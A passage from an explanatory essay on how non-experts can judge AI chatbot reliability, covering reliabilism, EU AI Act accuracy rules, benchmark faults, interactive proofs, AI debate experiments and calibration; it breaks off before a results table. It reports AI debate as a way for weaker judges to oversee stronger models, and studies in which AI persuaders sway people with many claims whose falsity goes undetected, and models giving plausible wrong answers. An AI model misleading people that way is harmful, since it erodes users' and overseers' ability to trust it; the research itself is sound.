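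Published tests would give the user evidence of reliability, which the clairvoyant lacks. She still couldn't explain why a particular answer is right, but she would have a reason to expect it to be. The case for testing requires only that, and it doesn't depend on whether reliabilism is the right theory of justification.

### Computers whose steps nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek apply reliabilism to computer simulations, such as those used to study epidemics. A large simulation goes through far too many steps for anyone to check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who doesn't know all of the steps that matter for justifying its result. Under Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism*, researchers are still justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process, and they can find out whether it is without following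 every step.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for a simulation's reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that quite different models share. The third is the past successes and failures of the techniques used to build the simulation. The fourth is expert judgment, which they consider rather weak by itself.

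Their example of robustness is a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into geographical cells connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of people who fell ill was larger by 5% to 10% in the simulation with cells. The agreement is some evidence that the predicted timing doesn't result from the way either team simplified the world.

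Durán and Formanek were not writing about language models, and some of their evidence is harder to get for a chatbot. Verification is of little use because nobody has a mathematical model of good medical advice that the chatbot is supposed to solve. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between the two epidemic simulations, since Kim and colleagues found that language models share many errors. Evidence of a chatbot's reliability must therefore come mostly from validation, which means comparing its answers with answers that experts know to be correct.

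The tests themselves might be unreliable. Durán and Formanek give the example of a simulation that gets its random numbers from a faulty generator. Traditional reliabilists don't require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think that a researcher who trusts a verification procedure should be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

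A novice who relies on others to test a system must still trust the testers. She would have to judge them by indirect signs, which is difficult. But one testing body may examine hundreds of systems, so she has fewer sources to judge. If the testers publish their methods, other experts can also look for mistakes.

### Accuracy without an explanation

Some people think that a record of accuracy is not enough in medicine. A doctor can ask a specialist whether he considered a certain symptom, and expects him to justify his answer. Many systems that read medical scans don't allow this. Developers train them on large numbers of scans with known diagnoses, and the systems may be very accurate even though nobody understands how they distinguish one scan from another.

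Medicine has often managed without such explanations, however. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without knowing for certain why it works. They have also had convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make it less likely to return. A patient who asked her surgeon to explain the operation would have heard a convincing answer, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false and that such drastic surgery was unnecessary.

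The best case for explanations comes from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues. An AI system that predicted which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, but only because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have sent away some of the patients in most danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate system that let them see how it treated asthma and correct it.

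Those who put accuracy first can reply that the system passed a test for the wrong task. Predicting who will die under normal care is different from deciding who needs care, so testers should approve a system only for the task they tested it on. This rule seems right, but somebody still has to notice that the tasks differ. Here people noticed because they could see how asthma affected the system's predictions. Explanations may therefore be most useful to the testers, who know enough medicine to be surprised by them.

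Explanations might also help doctors use a system well. A doctor who understands a slightly less accurate system may know when to overrule it, but she may overrule a more accurate system at the wrong times if she doesn't understand it. Researchers can find out whether this happens by testing doctors and systems together.

### What the EU requires providers to declare

The European Union has written part of this approach into law. Its AI Act sets special requirements for *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or assessing people's credit, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, must declare the system's accuracy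 and how it was measured.

This information goes into the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces other articles, which require providers to choose their test metrics and thresholds beforehand. This makes it harder to try many measures and report only the most flattering one. The test data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

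Providers have to name the metric, which matters because accuracy alone can mislead. Suppose one in fifty of the moles that people photograph is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A system that calls every mole harmless is 98% accurate but misses every melanoma. A buyer would need to know what share of melanomas the system finds and how many harmless moles it reports as dangerous.

The Act doesn't set a number for "appropriate" accuracy. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the term's meaning as an open question and describes the Act's broad scope as a central challenge. A threshold that suits a system for sorting job applications may make no sense for one that controls a machine.

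These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates that law's publication to 24 July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

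Even then, most novices won't be the intended readers of the instructions. Providers write them for *deployers*, and the definition that the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes excludes anyone who uses a system for a "personal non-professional activity". An employer who buys a system for sorting applications will receive its accuracy figures, but the Act doesn't require the provider to send them to the applicants. A woman at home who asks a chatbot about her headache isn't a deployer either, and a general-purpose chatbot doesn't usually count as high-risk just because people ask it about their health.

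### Which class a question belongs to

Suppose she did get a figure, and it said that the chatbot is right about 95% of medical questions. She wants to know how likely it is to be right about hers. The 95% may be an average of very different numbers:

| Kind of question | Questions | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 18 | 98% |
| Rare | 100 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

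Nearly two thirds of the system's errors are on the rare tenth of the questions. If a wrong answer would do the user ten times as much harm as a right one would do good, she should follow the advice only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. The system's accuracy meets that threshold overall and on common questions, but it is far enough below it on rare ones that following the advice there would be a serious mistake.

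The overall figure also depends on who is asking. At a specialist clinic where half the questions were of the rare kind, the same chatbot would be right only 83% of the time. The 95% would still be accurate for the questions the testers used.

Dividing questions into classes doesn't fully solve the problem, because every question belongs to many classes. If a woman of 60 asks in Portuguese about a sudden headache, her question belongs with questions about headaches, about sudden headaches, from women of 60, and in Portuguese, and the chatbot may not be equally reliable on each. Very broad classes hide the differences that matter to her. The narrowest class contains only her own question, on which the chatbot is either right or wrong, and a tester can't tell her which without answering the question. Reliabilists face the same difficulty, known as the *generality problem*, when they have to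 say which process produced a belief.

Narrow classes also require a lot of testing. For each class, testers need about 300 answers without an error to rule out an error rate above 1%, so a hundred classes would take some 30,000 questions, each with an answer that an expert has checked.

The hardest part for a novice is knowing which class her question belongs to. A doctor would recognise that a headache that peaks within seconds is unlike an ordinary one, but a patient may not think to mention how quickly it came on. If the classes are "migraine" and "bleeding around the brain", she needs a diagnosis before she can look up how far to trust the chatbot's diagnosis. This is a new form of the sceptical argument in the *Charmides*, because only someone who knows medicine can tell which test result applies.

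Testers can reduce this difficulty by choosing classes that users can recognise. Users can usually tell whether they are pregnant or over 65, whether a symptom began suddenly, and which language they are typing in. Similarly, the leaflet in a box of aspirin tells people with a stomach ulcer to avoid the tablets, and most of them already know they have one.

She doesn't need to be certain which class her question is in either. In the example above, following the advice is worthwhile until she thinks the chance that her question is of the rare kind is more than about 24%. Fairly crude warning signs might be enough for her to recognize when she has passed that point. But they would have to be signs of where the chatbot fails, which may not be the cases that doctors find difficult.

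### Whether success carries over

When people have no test result for their kind of question, they guess from what they have seen the system do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an AI system was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a system had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

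For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They seemed to understand, for example, that knowing about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. They were also more inclined to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. Both habits are sensible, but people still made mistakes. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions some football players held after a series of swaps, and people who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer another question of the same kind. It got that question wrong, although the wording was almost identical.

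A better model can lead to worse results if people expect too much of it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions in arithmetic and 50 in each kind of calculus. She sees that the first model can't do calculus, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers. She concludes that the second is good at mathematics, gives it all 200 questions, and gets 50 wrong answers. The second model also gives her 50 more right answers than the first, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

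To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model on the survey answers to predict what people would expect, and compared its predictions with the performance of eight models. They scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its answers, varying the weight given to mistakes. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. If they required 99%, so that mistakes counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

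That reversal attracted attention, but the gap is only 0.013, and people made their predictions after seeing a single answer. The absolute scores are more worrying because they show that, after one example, people could not tell where either model would fail. Mistakes were weighted so heavily that a score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions.

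A system that can answer hard questions is not necessarily safe to rely on for easy ones. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported on several families of language models. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even on the easiest, the larger and more heavily trained models made errors that people did not always spot. These models also avoided fewer questions. The researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner said in a comment for Science Media Centre Spain that they tended to give plausible but incorrect answers instead.

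Zhou and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures in models too recent for the article to cover, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Because they picked the examples, these show that such failures still occurred but not how often. All the models in both studies are now old, and current ones would get many of the same questions right, so the studies provide little evidence of how often users encounter such failures today. They do show that people can't safely assume that what is easy for a person is easy for an AI system. Someone who can do multivariable calculus has almost certainly learned single-variable calculus first, but a language model doesn't have to learn subjects in the order of a school curriculum.

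Regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, so a doctor who prescribes it for something else knows that she is going beyond the evidence. Testers could treat an AI system that reads eye scans the same way, approving it for one disease and one type of camera. But a general-purpose chatbot has no list of approved uses. People use it because it will answer almost anything, including questions that no tester thought of.

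### Faults in the tests

The published score may be wrong even for a well-defined class of questions. Developers usually compare AI systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed way of marking answers. One of the best-known, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real software faults, and a system has to change the code so that it passes automatic checks. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after human programmers had reviewed the problems, hence "Verified".

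In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI staff had audited 138 problems, chosen because AI systems often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. This selection means the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could have scored 84% or less.

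The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers a published solution can pass without being able to repair unfamiliar code. Faulty checks lower scores and remembered solutions raise them, so a reader can't correct a score without knowing the size of each effect. Experts did find these faults, as defenders of testing would hope. But by then developers had been comparing their systems on the benchmark for about a year and a half, and a novice would have had no reason to doubt the scores.

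A score can also depend on the software around the model. Suppose testers give one model the same set of puzzles twice. The first time, they use the same set-up as for every other company's models, and the model solves 60% of the puzzles. The second time, they use software from the model's developer that records the model's earlier attempts, and the model solves 95%.

Both figures would be correct. The lower one is better for comparing the model with its competitors under the same conditions, and the higher one shows what it can do with tools designed for it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a product built on the model would want to know which set-up the product resembles. The company that built the product could tell her, but she probably wouldn't know to ask.

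## The view that a novice can check answers by questioning and proof

A user who knows how often a chatbot is right about a kind of question still doesn't know whether the answer on her screen is right. Defenders of questioning and proof think she can sometimes check that answer herself, even if she could never have found it. The oldest way to do this is to ask more questions.

### Socrates and the general

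In Plato's *Laches*, the general Laches defines courage as endurance of the soul (192). He agrees with Socrates that courage is always fine and that foolish endurance is harmful and therefore not fine, so courage must be wise endurance. Socrates then asks about two soldiers. One stands firm because he has worked out that help is coming and that his side has the better ground. The other stands firm against him without these advantages. Laches calls the second man braver, although he admits that this man's endurance is more foolish (193), and so he contradicts himself.

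Socrates can test Laches's answers about courage without knowing what courage is. He only has to see that the answers can't all be true, and he doesn't need to know which are false. The argument in the *Charmides* that only a doctor can test a doctor doesn't account for this kind of test.

Aristotle explains in chapter 11 of *Sophistical Refutations* how someone can test another person's knowledge of a subject without knowing it himself. The questioner should ask about consequences of the subject that people can know without having mastered it, but must know if they have (172a). For example, a man who claims to be a harbour pilot but thinks that high tide comes at the same hour every day can't be one, and anybody who has lived by the sea can show that he is wrong. Aristotle adds that even amateurs test people in this way.

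Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it, since a pretender can learn about tides too. He can also be wrong without contradicting himself. If a map shows every road a mile too far east, no two parts of it conflict. A healer who believes that all illness comes from too much blood can give consistent answers to many questions about how to bleed patients.

Failing under questioning isn't conclusive either. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one, and people who are good at something may be bad at talking about it. Laches was an experienced general, and his confusion about how to define courage doesn't show that he was bad at commanding troops.

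How much a novice learns from questioning depends on how well pretenders prepare. Suppose that 5% of real experts and 60% of pretenders contradict themselves during an interview. Getting through it without a contradiction then multiplies the odds that someone is an expert by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If pretenders practise until only 10% of them contradict themselves, the multiplier falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the interview is nearly useless. Language models have, in effect, prepared for questions on almost everything, and Ding's tests of GPT-4.1 showed that a chatbot's sticking to its answer can be weak evidence that the answer is reliable.

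### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers can be checked completely by people who couldn't have found them. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 needs 23 divisions to get to 83 if she tries the prime numbers in order. If a chatbot gives her the answer 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. When the product has many hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a method by which ordinary computers could find them in a practical amount of time.

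It doesn't matter here who gave the answer or why. The user accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, even if the source is usually wrong. She needs to know how to multiply, which is much easier to learn than how to find factors.

Few questions have answers this easy to check, and sometimes only one of the possible answers is. If a chatbot finds a flight to Lisbon for 80 euros, the user can confirm the price on the airline's page. If the answer is that no flight costs less than 200 euros, she would have to search them all. If she asks about a headache and the answer is a migraine, she has no simple calculation that would confirm it.

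### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so checking a proof takes both expertise and time. A *formal proof* includes every step and is written in a language with exact rules. Each line must be an assumption or follow from earlier lines by a permitted step. A program called a *proof assistant* checks each line and rejects the proof if any line breaks the rules. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines receiving a proof in a letter from a stranger in Erode, India. Studying it would take hours, but a proof assistant could check its logic if the stranger had written it in the right syntax.

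On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts covered 372 families of results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs, but not all, also had versions in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

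A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Human readers easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof assistant would normally reject a step that depends on one. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that about half of the results had not been fully verified before publication.

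Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when translating the theorem into Lean, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves the formal statement. Lean would correctly accept this disproof, even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

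Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to compare the two statements. This matters especially when the same AI system has written both. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model had formalised its own arguments in an earlier release. Statements and definitions are usually much shorter than proofs, so Lean leaves the expert far less to read, but the novice still needs the expert to make the comparison.

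Formal proof is also of little use outside mathematics and programming. A proof assistant could confirm that a dose follows from a formula and a patient's weight, but not that the formula is right for the patient, because that isn't a matter of logic.

### Testing a more powerful prover

Even when a claim has no short proof that a checker could read, she may be able to test it by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a man claims he can tell apart two wines that taste the same to her. She can toss a coin to choose a bottle, pour a glass out of his sight, and ask him which wine it is. If he can't tell, he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, and for twenty times it is about one in a million. She can therefore become almost certain that he tastes a difference without tasting it herself. But she can't use this test to find out which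 wine is better, because she has no questions about quality to which she already knows the answer.

Computer scientists have studied *interactive proofs* since the 1980s. In these, a checker with little computing power questions a *prover* who has much more and may be lying. One of the main methods lets the checker verify sums that are too long for it to calculate.

Suppose the prover and the checker both know a formula g with 30 variables, in which no variable has a power above 2. The prover claims that S is the total of g over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1, a sum of more than a billion values. The checker can calculate one value of g but not a billion. To keep the numbers small, both use only remainders after division by a prime number p, which is about a million.

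1. The prover sends a formula h(x). He claims it gives the total when the first variable is x and the other 29 take all their possible settings.
2. The checker tests whether h(0) + h(1) = S.
3. She picks a random number r below p and asks him to show that the total with the first variable set to r really is h(r).
4. They do the same with the second variable, then the third, and so on. After 30 rounds every variable has a fixed value, and she calculates g once herself.

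If S is wrong, the true formula would fail the test in step 2, so the prover has to send a false one. Two different formulas with no power above 2 give the same result for at most two values of x. Unless r is one of those two, h(r) is also wrong, and he has to defend another false claim in the next round. If this happens in every round, he ends up defending a false value of g, and she can calculate the true one. His chance of avoiding detection is at most 30 × 2/1,000,000, or 0.006%.

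In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, showed that such methods let a checker with a reasonable amount of time verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if the computer would take longer to solve the problem than anyone could wait. The result is a strong answer to the sceptic, but it covers only questions that somebody can state as exact mathematics.

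### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar method for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If one step in a twenty-step argument is false, the opponent will point it out and the judge can concentrate on that step. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that their early experiments used image classification, with debaters revealing information to a judge who could see only part of what they saw.

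Later researchers tested debate on people. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about a text that only the debaters could read. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar design with AI debaters and found that making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate.

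In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a task more like asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, because no hidden text contained the answer. Participants chose between two statements about a development such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

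| Experiment | Advantage of the debaters | Judges right after a debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Could read the text | 84% | 74% with a single adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Could read the text | 88% | 60% without help |
| Carro and colleagues | Knew more about the subject | 58% | 41% before the debate; 49% with a single adviser |

When debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see, a genuine quotation gives her evidence she can assess herself. When two chatbots argue about supersonic aircraft, she has only their claims about what happened. This may explain why the judges in Carro's experiment did so much worse, although the questions and participants also differed.

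The improvement from 41% to 58% was statistically significant, but around half of it could come from people becoming unsure of a false belief. There were two options, so if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed at random the second time, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Judging from the percentages, only about 92 people read these debates and 80 talked to the single adviser. In groups that small, the difference between 58% and 49% could be due to chance.

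Combining several people's judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the share of correct group decisions rose from 46% to 65%. Discussing the question after the debate did not help. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 74% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments.

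A user could also leave the judging to another AI system, though results so far are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with human personas were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that debates helped some AI judges and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

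Comparing debate with a single adviser can make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that an adviser may be artificially weak when researchers make it defend an answer it wouldn't have given. A judge who always followed the adviser in these experiments would be right half the time. If a real chatbot correctly answers about 90% of questions of some kind, a user who simply accepts its answers will do better than the judges did in any of the three experiments. Debate is more promising when the user doesn't know how reliable the source is or suspects that it has a reason to mislead her.

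### When one side is much more persuasive

Debate also depends on the two sides being roughly equal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about British policy in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and they moved participants' agreement 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

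The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They replied in under a second with about 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

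Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or invented things. Listeners did worse here than in the study by Jones and colleagues, which found a small advantage for true answers.

Each participant in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment heard only one side, and the policy questions had no answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that AI systems can make people choose wrong answers when an equally able opponent replies. It does suggest what might happen if a doctor argued with a chatbot in front of a patient. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. If ten of a chatbot's claims were false, the doctor could spend all her time answering three and leave seven unanswered.

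### Explanations and evidence

Most users won't arrange a debate, but many chatbots already give reasons and sources with their answers. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these help ordinary people check facts. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims, with an AI system's verdict on whether each claim was true and two documents the system had used. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, some got one of why the system was more or less certain, and others got neither. They could use the verdict or say that it needed more research.

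Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so about 67% of those they used were right. The kind of explanation made no statistically significant difference to these rates. But explanations led people to read less. Just over half of the participants with an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one.

The experiment can't show how much the documents contributed to people's success, because everyone could open them and there was no comparison group without them. Participants did say that they found the documents more useful than anything else. The conditions were also unusually good, since the documents were on the same page as the verdict and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside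 sources.

A novice who reads a document must still decide whether to believe it. The researchers had removed the sources' names and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess where the documents came from anyway, and found them more credible if they contained statistics. A novice who reasons this way can check whether a chatbot has summarised a page correctly, but not whether the page is right.

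*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked at how often people recover from a wrong AI answer by rejecting it and finding the right one. In one experiment, 100 students did puzzles in which they had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. Most saw answers from an AI system that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Those who also read its written explanations recovered from 16% of its errors, while those who saw the probability it gave to each option recovered from 38%. The differences in recovery between the groups weren't statistically significant (p = 0.055), and neither were the differences in how often people accepted right answers.

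In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. After seeing the AI system's answer, 27 students were right 50% of the time. After reading or viewing its explanation, they were right 49% of the time, but their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5.

Explanations did much better with logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI system was again right on six questions out of ten, and each of the four groups had 20 students.

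| What students saw besides the AI answer | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered from | Students' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| The AI system's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| An expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| A probability for each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |

Students who read the AI system's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to do better than the AI system alone. Cohen and colleagues also report a significant overall difference in recovery, but their paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake.

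One reason for the success may be that a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of an explanation against the question. The puzzles also contained everything needed, but their explanations described shapes in words, which may be harder to follow. Even with the logic questions, the students left more than half of the system's errors uncorrected. An explanation of a medical answer would probably help them less, because it would refer to facts about the body that aren't in the question.

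### A button for checking

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a simpler aid on 477 people. Participants asked what they thought was a new AI health assistant a question, and it gave them false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, mentions the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. One group saw only a small warning that the information might be wrong, a second had to click a button that checked the answer, a third had the same button but clicking it was optional, and a fourth had neither a warning nor a button.

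The warning alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so their lower trust may not be an effect of the check. The group that had to click is better evidence of the check's effect because its members had no choice.

A check of this kind also differs from multiplying 83 by 97, since the user relies on whoever runs the check instead of examining the evidence herself. And because the assistant's information was always false, someone who distrusted everything would have done perfectly. To test whether the button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers would have to include some true answers and see whether people who clicked still believed them.

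## The view that the system should say how far to trust it

A user can't see where a chatbot is weak, but the underlying model may contain information about this. Suppose its training text included thousands of consistent passages about migraines and a few conflicting ones about a rare kind of headache. The model will probably spread its probabilities over more possible answers when asked about the rare headache. If the developer can turn this difference into a number, the chatbot can show 95% confidence in one answer and 40% in another, and reply "I don't know" when the number is lower still. The user could read these numbers without any medical knowledge, and without working out whether her question was one the chatbot tends to get wrong.

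People who can check the answers also want the system to say how far to trust it. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools usually give no good indication of how confident they are, or else always claim complete certainty. Tao doesn't mind tentative suggestions if they come with a warning. The warning saves a mathematician time by showing her which proofs to check first, but a novice who can't check anything depends on it much more.

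### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats being "calibrated" as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and should not express more or less confidence in a belief than it has, even if this puts it at odds with an official scientific body. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, and it lists unnecessary caveats among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful.

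OpenAI (2025) gave more detailed instructions in the October version of its Model Spec. It told models to express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By default, models were to use phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only if a user or developer asked for them.

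This ranking isn't enough to determine when a model should decline to answer, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and a ranking gives only the order. The preference for ordinary phrases also has a drawback, because a user who should follow advice only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right can't tell whether "I think" meets that standard.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The 2025 instructions therefore show how OpenAI has approached the problem, but its current wording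 may differ. These documents state the companies' aims, and only measurements can show how close their models come to meeting them.

### Why calibration is not enough

A system's stated confidence is *calibrated* if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, about 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence are right, and so on. A calibrated system can still be of little use. In the table, two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

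| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Second | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| Second | 20% | 20 | 4 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated. The first tells the user how far to rely on it in general, which is useful, but doesn't help her pick out its 20 errors. If she accepts only the second system's 95% answers, she avoids 16 of its 20 errors and loses only 4 right answers. ChatGPT's notice to check important facts has the same weakness as the first system, because it appears with good and bad answers alike.

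Researchers often use *AUROC* to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first system scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second scores 0.875.

A high AUROC isn't enough either. A system that reported 99% confidence in all its right answers and 97% in all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but a user who took those numbers literally would accept the wrong answers too.

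### Getting a number out of a model

The most direct source of a confidence estimate is the set of probabilities that the model computes as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probability of each option. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites 2022 work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Free text is harder because a model can divide its probability among many wordings of the same answer. Later training can also distort the probabilities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on a set of exam questions were much better calibrated before its later training than after it. People who use a commercial chatbot usually can't see these probabilities.

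Anyone can ask the chatbot how confident it is, however, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these methods in September 2026. They put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and requested a confidence with each answer. In a second request, they gave the model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be true. They also asked each question three more times and counted how many of the new answers matched the first. After they dropped one disputed question, about the origin of French fries, the AUROC figures were:

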